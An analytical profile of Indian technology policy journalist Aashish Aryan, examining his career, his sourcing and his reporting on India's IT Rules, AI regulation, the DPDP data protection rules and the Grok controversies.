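# Aashish Aryan, Indian technology policy journalist

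## Education, employers and the technology policy beat

Aashish Aryan is an Indian journalist who reports on technology policy from New Delhi for Business Standard, a daily business newspaper. He has been a senior assistant editor there since January 2025, after posts at the Indian Express and the Economic Times, two other national English-language dailies. He writes about what the Indian government does or plans to do about online platforms, personal data, artificial intelligence and electronics manufacturing, and about the companies affected. He also oversees the newspaper's legal coverage, and his earliest bylines on its website are court reports.

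### From engineering to the courts, and back to technology

Most of the public record of his career comes from two short profiles. According to *Aashish Aryan*, his author page at Business Standard, he trained as a computer science engineer, holds a postgraduate diploma in English journalism from the Indian Institute of Mass Communication in New Delhi, and is in charge of legal coverage. The page also lists his current title and more than a decade in Indian newsrooms, but not his earlier employers. The Org's *Aashish Aryan*, an entry in an online directory of company staff, is the only source for those employers, his engineering college (Dr M G R Educational and Research Institute in Chennai), the year of his diploma (2014) and the month he started his current job.

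The Org lists the diploma as one in mass communication. The newspaper's version is probably right, since the institute teaches a diploma course in English journalism and The Org seems to have mistakenly taken its wording from the institute's name.

Aryan presumably started at Cogencis Information Services, a financial news and data company, since The Org lists it last among his employers. He was a senior correspondent there and covered business stories at the High Court and at quasi-judicial bodies, the specialist tribunals that settle disputes over matters such as insolvency or telecoms. He then worked as a principal correspondent at Business Standard and at the Indian Express. At the Economic Times he was a special correspondent and deputy head of the technology bureau.

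Neither profile gives dates for his jobs at the Indian Express and the Economic Times. Business Standard's list of his stories stops at 26 January 2019 and resumes on 31 January 2025, so he most likely worked at the other two papers in the six years between. His January 2024 story on planned rules against bias in AI systems also falls in that gap, and the gap fits The Org's date for his return to Business Standard. It is less clear when his first spell there began. The oldest story listed on the newspaper's website is from 6 January 2019, but its archive of his work may not go back to the start.

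Nearly all of his January 2019 stories came from courts and tribunals. In three weeks he covered the Supreme Court's decision to uphold the Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code, India's law on failed companies, and the National Green Tribunal's order that Volkswagen pay a ₹100 crore fine (a crore is ten million) over devices that cheated emissions tests. He also reported a dispute between the telecom operators Jio and Reliance Communications over spectrum dues, and the central bank's statement to the Supreme Court that it did not want cryptocurrencies to spread "like contagion". Some of his early technology stories were therefore court stories, and he still writes them. In November 2026 he reported the Supreme Court's refusal to revive a ₹2,962 crore rescue plan for the electronics maker Videocon.

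### What the beat covers

Four terms recur in his work. MeitY, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, drafts and enforces most of India's rules on the internet, personal data and AI. The IT Rules, which the government notified on 25 February 2021 and has since amended, set the duties of online platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000. Safe harbour protects a platform from legal liability for what its users post, but only if the platform meets those duties. The DPDP Act, or Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, is India's general law on personal data.

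Much of the argument between platforms and the government is about safe harbour, an exemption for "intermediaries" that Parliament wrote into the IT Act in 2008. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* defines intermediaries as entities that store or transmit data on behalf of others. They include telecom and internet providers, online marketplaces, search engines and social media sites. Aryan explains in Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) that Section 79 of the act protects an intermediary that does not start a transmission, choose who receives it or alter what it contains. An intermediary loses this protection if it helps someone commit an unlawful act or leaves unlawful material up after a government notice or a court order.

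The threat of losing safe harbour gives the government leverage in individual disputes. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that the government had told the Delhi High Court that X was "liable to lose" the protection for failing to act on posts by the journalist Rana Ayyub. Years of covering courts help a reporter with such stories.

According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), the DPDP Act lets organisations process personal data with consent or for a use the act lists, and it puts extra duties on organisations it classes as significant. It covers AI companies because they handle personal data, as banks and hospitals do, and it creates no separate approval or audit regime for AI.

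One reporter can cover all this together with chip factories and phone exports mainly because the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) both writes rules for platforms and gives industry money and computing power. In Business Standard's list for May 2025, its minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announces the results of a government tender for graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, and, in coverage from the same day, calls for AI models in Indian languages. The ministry also runs the IndiaAI Mission, a ₹10,372 crore programme that supports Indian AI models, and subsidises makers of electronic components. A reporter with good contacts there will hear about several of these subjects from the same people.

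Telecoms have their own government department, but telecom operators are also intermediaries under the IT Act, and some of the same companies work in both telecoms and technology. Company news often involves policy indirectly. In May 2025 Aryan reported that OpenAI would store some business customers' data in India to help them meet local data rules. In November 2026 he reported that it would also run its models for them on Indian servers.

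Aryan also reports on subjects outside technology policy. In June 2025, after an Air India aircraft crashed at Ahmedabad, he interviewed pilots about bird activity near the runway and, later, about fatigue among crews. That summer he also wrote for Business Standard about satellite spectrum prices, Karnataka's draft law on gambling games and Foxconn's efforts to keep iPhone production going in India. In March 2025, he had covered the draft data protection rules and Grok, the chatbot built into X, for the same paper.

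Aryan shares coverage of MeitY with a Business Standard colleague, Ashutosh Mishra, whose author page lists the ministry's work on data protection, AI and cybersecurity as part of the beat. Another reporter may therefore have covered a development that is missing from Aryan's list.

He also writes about six stories a week. The newspaper's website lists his stories twenty to a page, and on 24 November 2026 those from mid-July 2025 were on page 22, which means he had published roughly 420 in sixteen months. At that pace, many are likely to be based on a single interview or announcement, and the list for that month supports this.

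### Where the stories come from

The newspaper listed twenty stories under his name between 29 October and 23 November 2026. Judging by their headlines and summaries, the stories break down by source as follows.

| Main source visible in the headline or summary | Stories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Company executive | 8 | The founder of Netskope on AI agents |
| Central government plan or decision | 5 | Approval of 12 electronics component projects |
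| Company announcement | 2 | GlobalFoundries' investment in Cyient Semiconductors |
| Court | 1 | The Supreme Court on Videocon |
| Industry body | 1 | ISIG on advanced chip packaging |
| Market researcher | 1 | Gartner's forecast of Indian IT spending |
| None visible | 2 | Companies' preparations for the DPDP Act |

The executive figure of eight is slightly high, because two are versions of one interview with the chief executive of R Systems, an IT company, published within minutes of each other. A bigger limitation is that a headline shows only part of a story's sourcing. The safe harbour story and another on Indian AI models both rely on unnamed officials, but their headlines don't mention this. An executive interview may also quote a second person further down. The count therefore gives only a rough picture of whom he talks to.

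**Executives** often know their company's plans, revenue and hiring before outsiders do, but they also have products to sell. The founder of Netskope told Aryan that companies should treat every AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) as untrusted until it proves otherwise. The advice may well be sound, but Netskope sells security software for that approach, known as zero trust. Teradyne's country manager predicted rising demand in India for chip-testing equipment, which Teradyne makes. Executives of the big platforms also have a stake in regulation. In June 2025 Google's regional policy head, Wilson White, praised India's approach to AI and warned against regulating too much too early.

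**Ministers and secretaries**, the latter being the civil servants who run ministries, can commit the government to something and have to answer for it afterwards. In January 2025 Vaishnaw said that India would have its own foundation model, a large general-purpose AI system, within eight to ten months. A forecast from a named person with a deadline is easy to check later. But ministers have an incentive to make a programme sound ahead of schedule, and they sometimes vouch for matters outside their control. Business Standard's list for April 2025 includes Vaishnaw's assurance that industry was confident of finding other suppliers of rare earths after China restricted exports, which manufacturers would have been better placed to give.

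Unnamed officials matter most in Aryan's reporting on future rules, because they can describe a proposal months before the public sees a draft. In the safe harbour story, a senior official argued that a platform whose algorithm ranks or promotes posts plays an active part in what happens to them and should not have blanket protection. Services that only carry messages from one user to another would keep it. Aryan also reported that the talks were at an early stage, that the change would require an amendment to the IT Act, and that consultations would take time. The ministry had not answered his email by press time.

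An official who speaks anonymously may want to see how companies react to a plan before anyone has to take responsibility for it. If the plan is then dropped, nobody has to explain why. The headlines offer some guidance, since "weighs" and "likely to" mark an intention and "approves" marks a decision. Three of the five government stories in the November count concern plans.

Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) shows how much the quality of such information can vary within one article. Officials told Aryan that the government might ask critical departments to avoid foreign companies' most advanced AI models altogether, which is useful to know. They also said that 12 startups were building 20 models under the IndiaAI Mission, and the story names several released models that a reader can look up. One official added that some domestic models had reached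 up to 80 per cent of the capacity of the leading ones. That figure is of very little use, because the story doesn't give a benchmark or say which models the official had in mind, and "capacity" could mean almost anything here. The official also belongs to the government that is backing the models.

Trade bodies can describe how a rule affects many companies at once, which a single executive cannot. Their submissions to ministries advocate for their members and usually set out a rule's costs more fully than its benefits. In April 2025 Victoria Espinel, who heads the software industry group BSA, asked India to relax its requirement that products in government tenders, including software, contain a minimum share of domestic work. BSA's members would know what compliance costs them, but a reporter would need other sources to judge whether the requirement helps Indian suppliers.

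Outside experts rarely appear in his headlines, though they may be common in his stories. In June 2025, industry experts told him that a Tamil Nadu tender for a million free laptops would lift sales of personal computers but might push down their value. Lawyers can work out what a clause in a draft would oblige a company to do, but many of them also earn fees from the companies that have to comply. Market researchers sell the forecasts they give to reporters.

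Stories based on **published documents** require the least trust from readers, because anyone can compare them with the text. On 4 November 2026, the day of the safe harbour story, Aryan also wrote Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026), about guidelines from India's computer emergency response team. The guidelines call on companies to classify AI systems by risk, report security incidents within six hours, monitor systems continuously and keep logs for 180 days. But a document doesn't show how strictly officials will apply it, so a reporter still has to ask people about that.

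Sometimes people with direct knowledge disagree. In July 2025, X blocked the Reuters account in India and said the government had asked it to. The IT ministry, MeitY, denied making any such request. Both had a reason to blame someone else, and Aryan's headline gave both versions.

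## The Indian Express and the Economic Times: the 2024 report on rules against AI bias

Two publications on internet freedom in India together cite five stories that Aryan wrote for the Indian Express between February 2020 and September 2021. He presumably wrote many more there. The citations give headlines and dates, which show what he covered but not whom he talked to.

Two of the five are about BharatNet, a government project to bring broadband to about 250,000 village councils. Freedom House's *India*, an assessment of internet freedom by a US research and advocacy group, cites both. On 26 February 2020 Aryan reported that the project was going to miss its deadline, with only a little over half of it ready for service. He was right: the government extended the deadline to June 2021, and in May 2021 only 62 per cent of the councils had a fibre connection ready for use. On 12 July 2020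 he covered a dispute over BharatNet's costs between private contractors and CSC, the organisation behind the common service centres that offer internet access in villages. The contractors accused CSC of acting as a monopoly. (The reference spells his name "Aaryan", but the newspaper and the subject leave little doubt that it is him.)

The other three are about the IT Rules. On 26 February 2021, the day after the government notified the rules, Aryan and a colleague, Pranav Mukul, reported that social media and streaming services would now be accountable for content. Under the rules, platforms have 36 hours to remove certain material after a government or court order, and those with at least five million users must appoint three officers in India. On 27 May 2021, Aryan reported that the ministry had asked the large platforms for those officers' details. The last of the five, from 27 September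 2021, is listed in the references of Prakash's *Internet Blocking and Shutdowns in India and International Human Rights Law* (2024). It covers a planned operating procedure likely to clarify companies' liability and two sections of the IT Act: Section 69A, which lets the central government block online content, and Section 79, on safe harbour. Aryan's story about narrowing safe harbour came five years later, in 2026.

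### The story of 4 January 2024

By the start of 2024 Aryan was at the Economic Times. In *Government likely to amend IT Act to add new rules for AI* (2024), he reported that the government was planning rules for AI companies and for generative models, which produce text, images and other content. This account of his story is second-hand, drawn mostly from The Free Press Journal's *Govt Said To Be Working On Fresh AI Rules To Control Bias* (2024), an article supplied by the news site Benzinga, and otherwise from Outlook Business' *Centre Likely To Amend IT Rules To Regulate AI, GenAI*. Both outlets were summarising Aryan's story, so their agreement doesn't corroborate the plan.

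The report's main claim was that the IT ministry would soon amend the IT Rules to require platforms to keep their algorithms and language models free of bias. Nobody would be allowed to release a model for public use if it was biased or had been trained on biased data. Bias would cover caste, religion, community and national security, and the ministry would consult on further criteria. Before release, models would have to go through stress tests and trials in a sandbox, a controlled setting where developers can find and correct faults.

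Taken literally, this plan was very strict. Language models pick up some of the prejudices in the human writing they learn from, so a ban on biased models could cover nearly all of them. The effect would depend on how officials measured bias and how much they would tolerate, and the two summaries give no details on either. National security is also an odd item on the list, because a model can treat people worse for their caste or religion, but it's hard to see an equivalent for national security. The officials may have meant answers that the government considers harmful to the state, which would be more a restriction on content than a safeguard against discrimination.

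The Free Press Journal and Outlook Business also reported that the amendments might cover deepfakes, other synthetic content and loan apps. Deepfakes are realistic fake images, recordings or videos, usually of real people. For loan apps, the ministry was considering a list of approved apps or a banking gateway that would block payments through unapproved apps. Loan apps have little to do with AI models, so Aryan's sources were probably describing a wider set of changes to the IT Rules, with AI as the most newsworthy part.

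Aryan did not name his sources for any of this. The Free Press Journal attributes the point about a legal obligation on platforms to an anonymous senior government official. Aryan credited the information about deepfakes and loan apps to "one of the persons", which implies at least two sources. Two officials who have seen the same proposal can confirm that it exists, but they may both be wrong about whether it will be adopted. Neither summary mentions a written draft.

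Ministers' public statements gave the story limited support. Outlook Business recalled that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the minister of state for IT, had spoken in Parliament in December 2023 about the need for guardrails on emerging technologies. He had also said that the data protection law and the existing IT Rules might help against harm from AI, but in neither remark did he promise an amendment. In April 2023 the government had told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI or regulation of its growth, as Mohanty and Sahu (2024) note in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a study for the think tank Carnegie India.

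Officials had a reason to amend the existing rules rather than wait for the planned Digital India Bill. The bill contained provisions on accountability for algorithms, but according to The Free Press Journal, it might be delayed until after the 2024 general election.

The headline refers to the IT Act, but the summaries mostly refer to the IT Rules. Only Parliament can amend the act, while the ministry can amend the rules itself by notification. Aryan's sources almost certainly meant the rules, because they expected the ministry to "notify" the changes soon, and a bill to amend the act would have been held up by the same election as the Digital India Bill.

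### The advisory of March 2024

The ministry's next step on AI was an advisory issued on 1 March 2024, eight weeks after the story. An advisory tells companies what a ministry expects of them without amending a law or a rule. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, describes three main demands. Platforms were to get the ministry's explicit permission before offering "unreliable" AI models to users in India. They were also to ensure that their systems did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections, and to label synthetic media and text so that people could identify it.

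Much of this resembles the January plan, which also addressed bias and synthetic content and included a check before release. But the check changed from testing models in January to having platforms ask the government for permission in March, which is much more intrusive if officials often refuse or answer slowly. The protection of elections was also new, at least compared with what the two outlets had reported.

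The advisory also had a more immediate trigger. Sinha notes that it followed an online exchange about how Google's Gemini chatbot had answered when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi is a fascist. Chandrasekhar had called the answer a direct violation of the rules for intermediaries and of criminal law. The ministry might well have issued some kind of notice after that even if it had never planned to amend the IT Rules.

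The ministry had issued advisories on deepfakes before Aryan's story appeared. In November 2023 it told large social media platforms to remove deepfakes within 24 hours of a complaint from the person affected, and in December it reminded all intermediaries of their existing duties. In January, Aryan reported that officials also wanted to write such demands into the rules.

Start-ups immediately objected to the March advisory, arguing that only giant companies could afford the extra testing and the approval process. On 4 March Chandrasekhar posted that it applied to "significant platforms" and not to start-ups. In a second post he said that a platform that released an under-tested model could be liable for unlawful content, and that asking for permission first would protect it.

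Sinha was not persuaded. The IT Act and the IT Rules don't define "platform", so it was unclear whom the minister had exempted. The ministry also didn't cite any legal power to demand prior approval or to protect a company that was breaking the law. And if permission worked as insurance, it made little sense to deny it to start-ups. This last objection seems to me the strongest, because it holds even if one accepts the minister's account of the advisory.

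Platforms also risked little by ignoring the advisory. According to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026), no rule at the time tied safe harbour to compliance with the ministry's advisories, and platforms could contest them or delay without consequence. Platforms could still lose safe harbour for breaching the IT Rules themselves, but an advisory was much weaker than the legal obligation described by the official in Aryan's report.

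The government soon replaced the advisory with one that did not require permission. The replacement was still in force in November 2024, when Mohanty and Sahu published their study. An official suggested to them that the original advisory had resulted from another agency's influence and was not the ministry's own idea. If so, the March advisory is weaker evidence that the ministry had been pursuing the plan Aryan reported. But this official was anonymous too, and by then people at the ministry had reason to distance themselves from a document that had embarrassed it.

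### The answer to Parliament

On 2 August 2024 Mahua Maji, a member of the upper house, asked the ministry whether the government had set a timeline for amending the IT Rules to regulate AI, and if not, why not. Readers of Aryan's story would have had much the same questions. She also asked whether the new rules would protect users' data and make AI systems' handling of it more transparent.

Jitin Prasada, by then a minister of state for IT, replied in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Amendment in IT Act to Regulate AI* (2024). He answered all four parts of the question together and did not mention AI. He described the existing rules on data security, the eleven types of content that the IT Rules prohibit and the ways users can complain. He said the government had amended the IT Rules on 28 October 2022 and 6 April 2023. Both dates are before Aryan's story, so the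 amendment that officials had expected "soon" had not appeared seven months after the story.

Prasada didn't say that the government had dropped the plan, or that it had never had one. Either could be true, since ministers often respond to awkward questions by describing what already exists. The heading of the question refers to the IT Act, although Maji asked about the IT Rules. The Economic Times headline has the same problem.

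### A wrong report or a changed plan?

| What Aryan's sources expected | What had happened by August 2024 |
|---|---|
| An amendment to the IT Rules on AI, soon | No amendment |
| A ban on releasing biased models | No ban; the March advisory told platforms not to permit bias |
| Testing before release | No binding duty; the ministry asked for permission instead, then dropped the demand |
| New rules on deepfakes and synthetic content | No new rules; the March advisory asked for labels |
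| New rules on loan apps | None in the IT Rules |
| A possible delay to the Digital India Bill until after the election | The delay happened |

The story was wrong about the timing and the legal form, but much more accurate about the subjects the ministry was about to take up. Deepfakes were easy to predict after the advisories of late 2023. Bias and some form of check before release were less obvious, and both appeared in an official document within eight weeks, so Aryan's sources probably knew what people in government were discussing.

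It is less certain that they were describing a settled plan. Mohanty and Sahu found that officials disagreed about AI. The IT ministry favoured a light touch, while some others in government wanted more regulation, and one official involved in AI policy complained to them that the ministry was not doing enough about the risks. Somebody with that view could have told a reporter what they hoped the rules would contain and made the rules sound closer to being decided than they were. I trust the claim that the ministry would act soon least, because it suited anyone who wanted to build momentum for strict rules.

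On balance, I think the plan changed. Some officials were probably working on binding rules in January, and the reaction to the March advisory showed them how much resistance even a non-binding version would meet. The election may also have played a part. There is no direct evidence for this sequence, because the government never publicly explained why no amendment followed. But what the ministry asked of platforms in March fits poorly with the idea that the sources made up the plan or Aryan misunderstood it.

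Parts of the idea lasted longer than the advisory. In November 2024 the ministry was still considering an amendment to the IT Act, which Mohanty and Sahu say would take less time than passing a new law. The India Forum's *Decoding the Amendments to India's IT Rules* describes updates to the rules, including provisions on synthetic content added in February 2026. Those provisions came two years after Aryan's story, far too late to count as "soon", and a duty to deal with synthetic content is much narrower than a ban on biased models.

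## Reporting on India's data protection rules, 2025 to 2026

The Indian government introduced a Personal Data Protection Bill in 2019. A joint committee of Parliament proposed many changes in December 2021, and the government withdrew the bill in August 2022. Parliament passed its replacement, the DPDP Act, in August 2023. The President assented on 11 August, eight days after the government tabled the bill, as Clyde & Co's *Brave New World* (2023) recounts. The IT ministry published draft rules on 3 January 2025 and the final DPDP Rules that November. According to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), the rules on the Data Protection Board, which hears complaints and imposes fines, applied at once. The rules on consent managers, companies through which people can give and withdraw consent, followed after a year. Nearly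 all the duties of ordinary companies start after 18 months, in May 2027.

### Limits on sending data abroad

Aryan's first story in this sequence appeared on 7 March 2025, two days after the consultation on the draft closed. In *Cross-border data transfer*, Aryan (2025) reported that Nasscom, the trade body of India's software industry, opposed a restriction on "significant data fiduciaries", organisations that have extra duties under the act. Under the draft, the government could name kinds of personal data that these organisations must keep in India. Nasscom doubted that this would make the data safer. The headline says the USIBC, which lobbies for American companies in India, also opposed the restriction.

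Nasscom also argued that the restriction was inconsistent with the spirit of the act, according to Storyboard18, a business news site. The objection has some merit. The Ministry of Law and Justice's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) lets the government bar companies from sending data to particular countries, whereas the draft rule let it bar particular data from leaving India at all. But the act also lets the government prescribe further measures for significant data fiduciaries, so the objection isn't decisive.

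Aryan's headline and opening give only the industry's side. A consumer view was available. Three days later, The Hindu BusinessLine's *Industry stakeholders flag compliance costs and obligations in DPDP Rules before finalisation* (2025) reported that the consumer group CUTS International wanted the government to analyse the rules' costs and benefits. Aryan's next interview on the subject was with another opponent of the restriction, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer. In Aryan's *'Blocking free flow of data a burden on growth, innovation'* (2025), Kaplan said that forcing companies to store data locally made no sense for countries whose own companies want to compete abroad.

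On 31 March, Aryan and Mookerji (2025) reported the government's side in *No change likely in DPDP rules on data storage, cross-border data transfers*, writing that it was unlikely to give way on either subject. They relied on unnamed officials, at least one of them at the IT ministry, and quoted no users or privacy groups. American negotiators had just raised the same rules in trade talks in Delhi, so officials had a reason to sound firm.

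The full story, available as Rediff's *No Digital Data Protection Act Change Likely* (2025), blurs the distinction between two clauses. It begins with the clause companies objected to, which covers data that must stay in India. It then quotes clause 14 and says this implies that companies must not share Indians' data with foreign governments' agencies. But clause 14 only lets the government set requirements for such sharing, which could range from some paperwork to a ban.

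The main forecast was nevertheless right. The final rules keep the restriction on significant data fiduciaries and add a sentence on who sits on the committee that advises the government about it. Clause 14 of the draft became rule 15 of the final rules. *From Draft To Reality* (Verma, 2026) compares the two texts and shows that the ministry rewrote the opening, which now says that companies may transfer data abroad. The wording of the condition that follows is unchanged.

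The story's smaller predictions were less accurate. A senior official expected the final rules in six to eight weeks, but they took 32. The ministry's top civil servant, S Krishnan, gave the same estimate in public a week later, according to Storyboard18's *DPDP’s final rules likely in 8 weeks* (2025), so Aryan's source was probably passing on what the ministry expected. Another official thought the ministry might cut the clause on security measures from seven parts to four or five, but the final version has all seven. The ministry did change the clause on consent for children and disabled people, as expected, by splitting it into two rules.

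The forecast did not include a change to Rule 8, which now requires companies to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year, even if a user deletes her account, so that the government can ask for them. The draft had no such general requirement. The omission doesn't make the story wrong, because the story was about where companies store data, not how long they keep it. But this change probably matters more to users than any of those the officials mentioned.

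### The final rules and their cost

Business Standard published five stories by Aryan on the final rules between 14 and 17 November 2025. The headline of the first says that the rules "mandate deleting user data after three years of inactivity", and its summary limits this to e-commerce, gaming and social media companies. The rules themselves apply the three-year limit only to shopping and social media platforms with at least 20 million registered users in India, and to gaming platforms with at least five million. The platforms must warn users 48 hours before deletion, and may keep the data users need to log in again or spend a stored balance. The three-year period can't start before the rules took effect, so no platform has to delete data under this limit before November 2028.

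Two other stories covered the likely demand for consent managers and the 14 years India had taken to get a privacy law. Their headlines and summaries don't name any sources, and both could be based largely on the published rules.

Aryan's story of 17 November, *Compliance cost may rise for firms* (2025), has many more sources. The version republished by Rediff as *DPDP to Push Up IT Costs for Banks, Firms* (2025) quotes or cites four lawyers, a consultant at EY, an executive of the security software company Quick Heal and an unnamed official of a state-owned bank. The lawyers, the consultant and the executive work for firms that can sell help with compliance, which the bank has to pay for. The story doesn't quote any users or privacy groups, so it covers the cost of the rules but hardly mentions how people benefit from them.

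The story's figures also lack detail. One lawyer said that companies in Europe had initially spent between $250,000 and $10 million on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, but the story doesn't relate this wide range to company size. According to the story, banks' IT costs, now 10 to 15 per cent of their spending, will rise, but it doesn't estimate by how much.

The story also gets a deadline wrong. It says companies must have a data protection and consent management system by November 2026. The rule that takes effect then covers the registration and duties of consent managers, but a company that merely collects its customers' data has until May 2027.

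None of the five headlines mentions an amendment to the Right to Information Act that worried advocates of open government. According to Scroll's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*, the amendment took effect at the same time. Critics said it would let officials withhold personal information about public servants even when the public had an interest in it. The government replied, in the Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), that another section still allows disclosure when the public interest outweighs the harm. A colleague of Aryan's may have covered the amendment for the newspaper, but a story on it would have been a natural place to hear from people outside industry.

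### Why AI training makes consent hard to honour

The remaining story, from 14 November, was *Training AI models using data may need a rethink* (Kawale and Aryan, 2025). It reported that companies would have to reconsider how they train internal AI models on customer data, and remove data that customers had not agreed to share for this purpose. Its sources were industry experts, including Ashok Hariharan, chief executive of the identity verification company IDfy. The opening cites no customer or privacy group.

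Consent under the act must be informed and specific. A company has to list the data it wants and say how it will use them, so a bank that collected payment records to run accounts can't train a model on them without new consent. The act lists some uses that need no consent, such as medical emergencies and court orders, but AI training isn't among them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI* also concludes that developers will mostly have to rely on consent. That is difficult for a company that doesn't yet know which models it will want to build in three years.

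The bigger difficulty is that a customer may withdraw consent at any time, as easily as she gave it. The company must then stop processing her data within a reasonable time and erase it, unless a law requires the company to keep it. Deleting her record from a database is straightforward, but it doesn't undo the changes that training on the record made to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

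Suppose a shop uses a simple model that predicts a customer's monthly spending as the average of past customers' spending. Five customers spent ₹10,000, ₹12,000, ₹14,000, ₹16,000 and ₹48,000, so the model predicts ₹20,000. The fifth customer withdraws her consent and the shop deletes her record. The model still predicts ₹20,000 until the shop recalculates the average from the other four, which lowers the prediction to ₹13,000. Before the recalculation, anyone who knows the other four amounts can work out hers by multiplying ₹20,000 by five and subtracting the other four, which total ₹52,000.

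The shop can remove her influence from an average by subtraction. Training a large neural network changes billions of weights in many small steps, each building on the last, so the surest way to remove one person is to retrain the model without her data. One customer among a million affects a model far less than one among five, but retraining takes about as much computation for one withdrawal as for a thousand. A company could collect requests and retrain occasionally, if the Data Protection Board accepts the delay as "a reasonable time".

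Kawale and Aryan cited experts who said that companies could delete the data used to train a model without making the model less efficient. This is true, but only because deletion doesn't change the model, so it wouldn't satisfy a customer who wants her data out of it. Hariharan was more concerned about the stored data than about the weights, since training repositories often keep old versions of user data. His priority makes sense in practice, because companies know how to delete stored copies and a leak of those copies would expose people directly.

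Whether the act requires more than deleting the stored data depends on whether a model's weights count as personal data, which the act defines as data about an identifiable individual. The weights might qualify if the model can be made to output a customer's address, but an average over a million people would not. Companies can also argue that training stays legal because withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. Deleting the stored data will probably be enough for most models, but the act doesn't specify this. In December 2025 Storyboard18 reported that policy experts still considered the matter unresolved.

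Several exemptions reduce the problem:

- **Public data.** The act doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone else has published under a legal duty. Its own example is a woman who blogs her views on social media. A developer can therefore collect her posts for training without asking her. But the exemption doesn't cover what a friend posts about her or what a hacker leaks, and a program that gathers billions of pages can't easily tell the difference.
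- **Research and statistics.** These are exempt if nobody uses the data for decisions about a particular person and the work meets the standards in the rules. A study of spending habits could qualify, but a model that decides who gets a loan could not.
- **Start-ups.** The government may free chosen companies, including start-ups, from the duty to give notice and from one of the duties to erase data. They would still have to erase data when a customer asks.
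- **Outsourcing.** Most of the act doesn't apply when an Indian company processes foreigners' data under a contract with a foreign client.

The public data exemption matters most for chatbots, whose developers train them largely on text from the web. Law School Policy Review (2026) calls the exemption clear and unqualified, and notes that the rules do little to narrow it. But the internet trade body IAMAI found the clause ambiguous, according to Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training*, although two of its members, Reliance Jio and Culver Max Entertainment, disagreed with its submission. Kawale and Aryan were right to focus on customer data, where companies can't rely on the exemption.

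### The deadline that didn't move

On 22 January 2026 the ministry met companies about the timetable. That night Aryan (2026) reported, in *Meity may cut compliance timeline for key DPDP rules*, that the ministry was "likely" to give significant data fiduciaries 12 months instead of 18 to comply with certain provisions. He relied on unnamed sources and quoted one unnamed industry executive, who said the change would be very difficult for any company. The ministry did not answer his email, and the article's opening doesn't quote anyone on behalf of users, who would have gained their rights sooner.

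The ministry did make the proposal. Storyboard18, citing a Moneycontrol report, quoted an email in which the ministry set out the cut after the meeting and asked for comments by 4 February. Mondaq, a site for law firms' articles, and the law firm Fox Mandal describe a proposal that went well beyond a six-month cut.

| Provision | Start under the final rules | Start under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
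| Extra duties of significant data fiduciaries | After 18 months | After 12 months |
| Keeping data and logs for a year | After 18 months | After 3 months |
| Conditions on transfers abroad | After 18 months | At once |
| Government demands for information from companies | After 18 months | At once |

So the deepest cuts were to provisions that give the government access to data or control over where the data goes. That would have been a good reason to call a privacy group for comment.

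A month later, Aryan interviewed Kevin Martin, Meta's chief of global policy, for *Meta Flags DPDP Compliance Timeline Concerns* (2026). Martin said that 18 months was already a short time to adjust all of Meta's systems, and that the government should keep to that timeline. He didn't say which systems would be late, and the published interview doesn't include a follow-up question about it. One would have been useful, because Meta has had to comply with Europe's data protection law since 2018. Some of the work would still be new, because India requires a parent's consent for everyone under 18 and companies must offer consent requests in English or any of 22 Indian languages.

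In March a senior official still said that the ministry was poised to cut the time limit to 12 months once it had industry's feedback, according to Devdiscourse's *India's Rapid Digital Shift*. A 12-month limit would have expired in mid-November 2026. On 18 November Business Standard ran a story by Aryan whose headline gives the deadline as May 2027. The story's summary lists what companies have to do by then, including applying withdrawals of consent across all their systems and strengthening AI safeguards. Neither the headline nor the summary identifies a source.

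The January forecast had therefore not come true, at least for companies in general. The headline leaves open an earlier date for significant data fiduciaries, but two guides from 2026 don't mention one. Bar and Bench's *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* gives 13 May 2027 as the date the main rules take full effect, and India Briefing's *India’s DPDP Compliance Deadline Is Approaching* gives 14 May. (The gazette dates the rules to 13 November 2025 and the government's press office to 14 November.) Aryan's headline had said only that the ministry "may" cut the period. That described a proposal still open for comment better than the "likely" in his first sentence.

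## Reporting on Grok and AI-generated content, 2025 to 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, a chatbot that publicly answers users on his social network X. Safe harbour covers posts by a platform's users, but Grok's answers come from the platform owner's software, so it is unclear who is liable for them.

The first Indian controversy over Grok was about bad language. According to the BBC's *Why Elon Musk's Grok is kicking up a storm in India*, it began in March 2025 when an X account called Toka asked Grok to list the account's ten best "mutuals", people who follow each other. When Grok was slow to answer, the user swore at it, and Grok soon became known for swearing back. On 20 March Aryan reported that the IT ministry had asked X's representatives in India about Grok's replies. Telecomlive reposted the story's opening as *Govt to check Grok’s responses for possible violations of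 India laws*. The opening's only source is a senior official, who said the government would act only if necessary.

In an agency report on ThePrint, another government source went further, saying that X could be held responsible for what Grok wrote. The source called this a personal view that needed legal scrutiny, so the government evidently hadn't settled the question yet.

### The explicit images of January 2026

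In the second, far more serious controversy, people were using Grok to make sexually explicit images of women and children. On 29 December 2025 the ministry told all social media companies to remove obscene content, in its third such advisory that year. Four days later it wrote to X about Grok. Aryan's story of 2 January, republished by Rediff as *Govt Orders X Review of Grok Over Explicit Content* (2026), quotes the letter at length. The ministry gave X 72 hours to review Grok's technology, procedures and governance and report back. It also wanted X to act against the accounts responsible and remove the images without destroying evidence. If X did not comply, it could lose safe harbour and face action under the criminal code.

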